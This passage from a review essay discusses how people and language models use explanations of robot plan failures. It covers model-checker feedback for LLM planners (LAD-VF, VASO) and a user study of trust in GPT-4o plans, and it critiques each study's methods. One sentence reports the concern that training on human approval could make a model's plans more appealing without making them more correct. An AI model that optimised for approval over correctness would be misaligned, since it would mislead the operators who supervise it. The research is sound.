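Even so, the results are relevant to the 2018 method. "We move east at grid 10" is close to a sentence from the 2018 template, and participants understood it better when it came with a reason. They also preferred the longer text, which casts some doubt on the idea that fewer sentences are easier to understand. The comparison is indirect because the 2020 software shortens its text by leaving out states, which the 2018 program does not do.

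In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), who were outside the group, tested how well non-experts could use explanations to identify the cause of a robot's failure and a solution. The simulated robot stopped while moving objects around a kitchen. Some participants got no explanation, and some read only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find an object. Others also read about the last successful action, the circumstances (such as the object being hidden from view), or both.

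Participants did best with both. Das and colleagues conclude that non-experts need to know why an action failed, not just which action failed. The 2018 sentences leave out what went wrong. But each kitchen failure was a single event with one cause, so the result may not apply to a violation that consists of many possible paths.

### When the reader is a language model

Topcu's group also began using model checkers to correct plans written by language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), the group points out that earlier systems that revised prompts in response to counterexamples still relied on people, and aims for a process "without any human intervention". The group's software converts each plan into a form that a model checker can test and ranks the plans by how many rules they satisfy. It then trains the language model to prefer the higher-ranked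 plans.

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the language model's prompt and leaves the model unchanged. If a plan breaks 3 of 15 driving rules, the software assigns it a loss of 3/15, or 0.2. A language model then suggests how to change the prompt to reduce the loss. Yang and colleagues report that compliance rose from 60% to over 90%. On the test tasks, the method scored 86% by itself and 95% when the prompt also contained hand-written examples, compared with 97.8% for the earlier training method. One advantage they see is that a person can read the revised prompt much more easily than changes to a model's internal parameters.

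The most recent version, *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), revises reusable robot skills, such as driving around an obstacle. Each skill consists of formal rules, code that connects the terms in those rules to the robot's sensors and commands, and a template for writing plans. When a plan fails the check, the software gives a language model a short text and the model rewrites the skill. The authors report 97.2% compliance in tests on a ground robot and a drone.

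The text in their examples states which rule was broken, for instance that the robot must stop after it sees a person, but does not describe the path that broke it. It therefore explains less than the 2018 sentences do for a human reader. It can be enough for a language model because the software can generate a new plan after each revision and check it again within minutes, while a person would not have the patience for such trial and error.

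People still have to make sure that the check is meaningful, because a language model writes the code that decides when "person observed" is true. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this code is unverified and that errors in it can invalidate the guarantees. The compliance figure also needs careful reading because it is the share of rules that a plan satisfies. A plan that breaks one rule in five scores 80%, even if the broken rule is the one about stopping for people.

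### Judging a language model's plans

If a language model's plan has not passed a model checker, someone may have to decide whether to accept it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang, Feng, Topcu and two colleagues tested how well people make this decision. They recruited 30 people online and paid them a bonus for correct judgments. In each task, participants read a plan for a robot with two grippers to move balls between rooms.

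The plans came from a classical planner, which searches systematically for the shortest solution, and from GPT-4o, a large language model asked to write a plan as a sequence of actions. The researchers used GPT-4o by itself, with explanations, and with refinement, in which participants picked one of two lines in the plan and the model rewrote everything from there on. The classical planner's plans were always correct, but the researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong in each version.

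Every participant judged two plans from each source, in random order, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale before and after an intervention. For the classical planner and the plain LLM planner, participants learned whether the plan was correct. In the explanation version, they also learned the reason, and in the refinement version, they saw the rewritten plan.

| Planner | When participants accepted or rejected the plan | Correct judgments out of 2 | Trust before and after |
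|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.76 | 5.68, 6.27 |
| LLM | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.52 | 3.97, 3.85 |
| LLM with explanation | After learning whether it was correct, and why | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain LLM planner |
| LLM with refinement | After seeing the rewritten plan | 1.38 | 4.12, 4.45 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's judgments, since the rise from 1.52 to 1.76 is statistically significant (p = 0.020). But the two groups of judgments are not comparable, because participants in the explanation version had just read whether the plan was correct and could have scored 2 out of 2 by repeating the answer. With the plain LLM planner, they had to work it out themselves.

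The difference is also small in absolute terms. The averages fit 29 participants rather than 30, so the analysis probably left one out. If so, participants judged 51 of 58 cases correctly with explanations and 44 of 58 without. The published test statistics are consistent with eight people doing better with explanations, one doing worse and 20 doing equally well.

The result suggests that people usually go along with an accurate verdict when it comes with a reason. It doesn't show that explanations help people find mistakes, or that the reasons had any effect. To test whether the reasons mattered, some participants would have to decide after reading the verdict alone.

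The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand. A language model that explains its own plan could miss a mistake it made while planning, and Gross and Spieker's tests suggest that such models still get many of the relevant facts wrong.

The comparison of trust is fairer. In both the plain and the explanation versions, participants knew whether the plan was correct before giving their second rating, so the explanation version added only the reason. Trust did not differ significantly between the two. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may care mainly about whether plans are correct, or that explanations may help them see a planner's limits. I doubt this means the explanations failed, because people have no good reason to put more trust in a planner that is wrong half the time.

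The classical planner's high score is less informative than it seems because all of its plans were correct. A participant who accepted every plan would have scored 2 out of 2 with the classical planner but only 1 with the plain LLM planner. However, participants trusted the classical planner significantly more, both before and after the message.

With refinement, correct judgments fell to 1.38 and trust rose slightly, although neither difference from the plain LLM planner was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have overtrusted the planner, assuming that it would correct itself when given the chance and then checking the new plan less carefully. The same model rewrote the plan, so the new version was not guaranteed to be better. Chen and colleagues add that training language models on human approval could make their plans more appealing without making them more correct.

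Overtrust would lead participants to accept more wrong plans, but not to reject more correct ones. The published averages combine these two kinds of mistake, so they can't show whether overtrust occurred. The planner's high error rate may also have kept participants alert. If a planner were wrong only once in a hundred plans, an operator would have much less reason to look closely, and overtrust could be a bigger problem.

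### Explanations while a robot is running

Participants in both of Feng's user studies read finished plans, with no robot waiting for their decision. Feng's later research is closer to the supervisor's situation. Feng's *CAREER* project, which ran from 2020 to 2025 with support from the US National Science Foundation, aimed to model people and machines together, including the uncertainty and variability of human behavior. The group's earlier drone papers had already included a model of the operator.

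Feng now describes a key theme of this work as "treating explanations and trust calibration as runtime control signals". A control signal is an input that steers a system while it runs. A robot designed this way might estimate how much its operator trusts it and choose its explanations accordingly. It could warn an operator who trusts it too much about a likely failure, give a doubtful operator the reason for a sound decision, and stay silent when the operator has no time to read.
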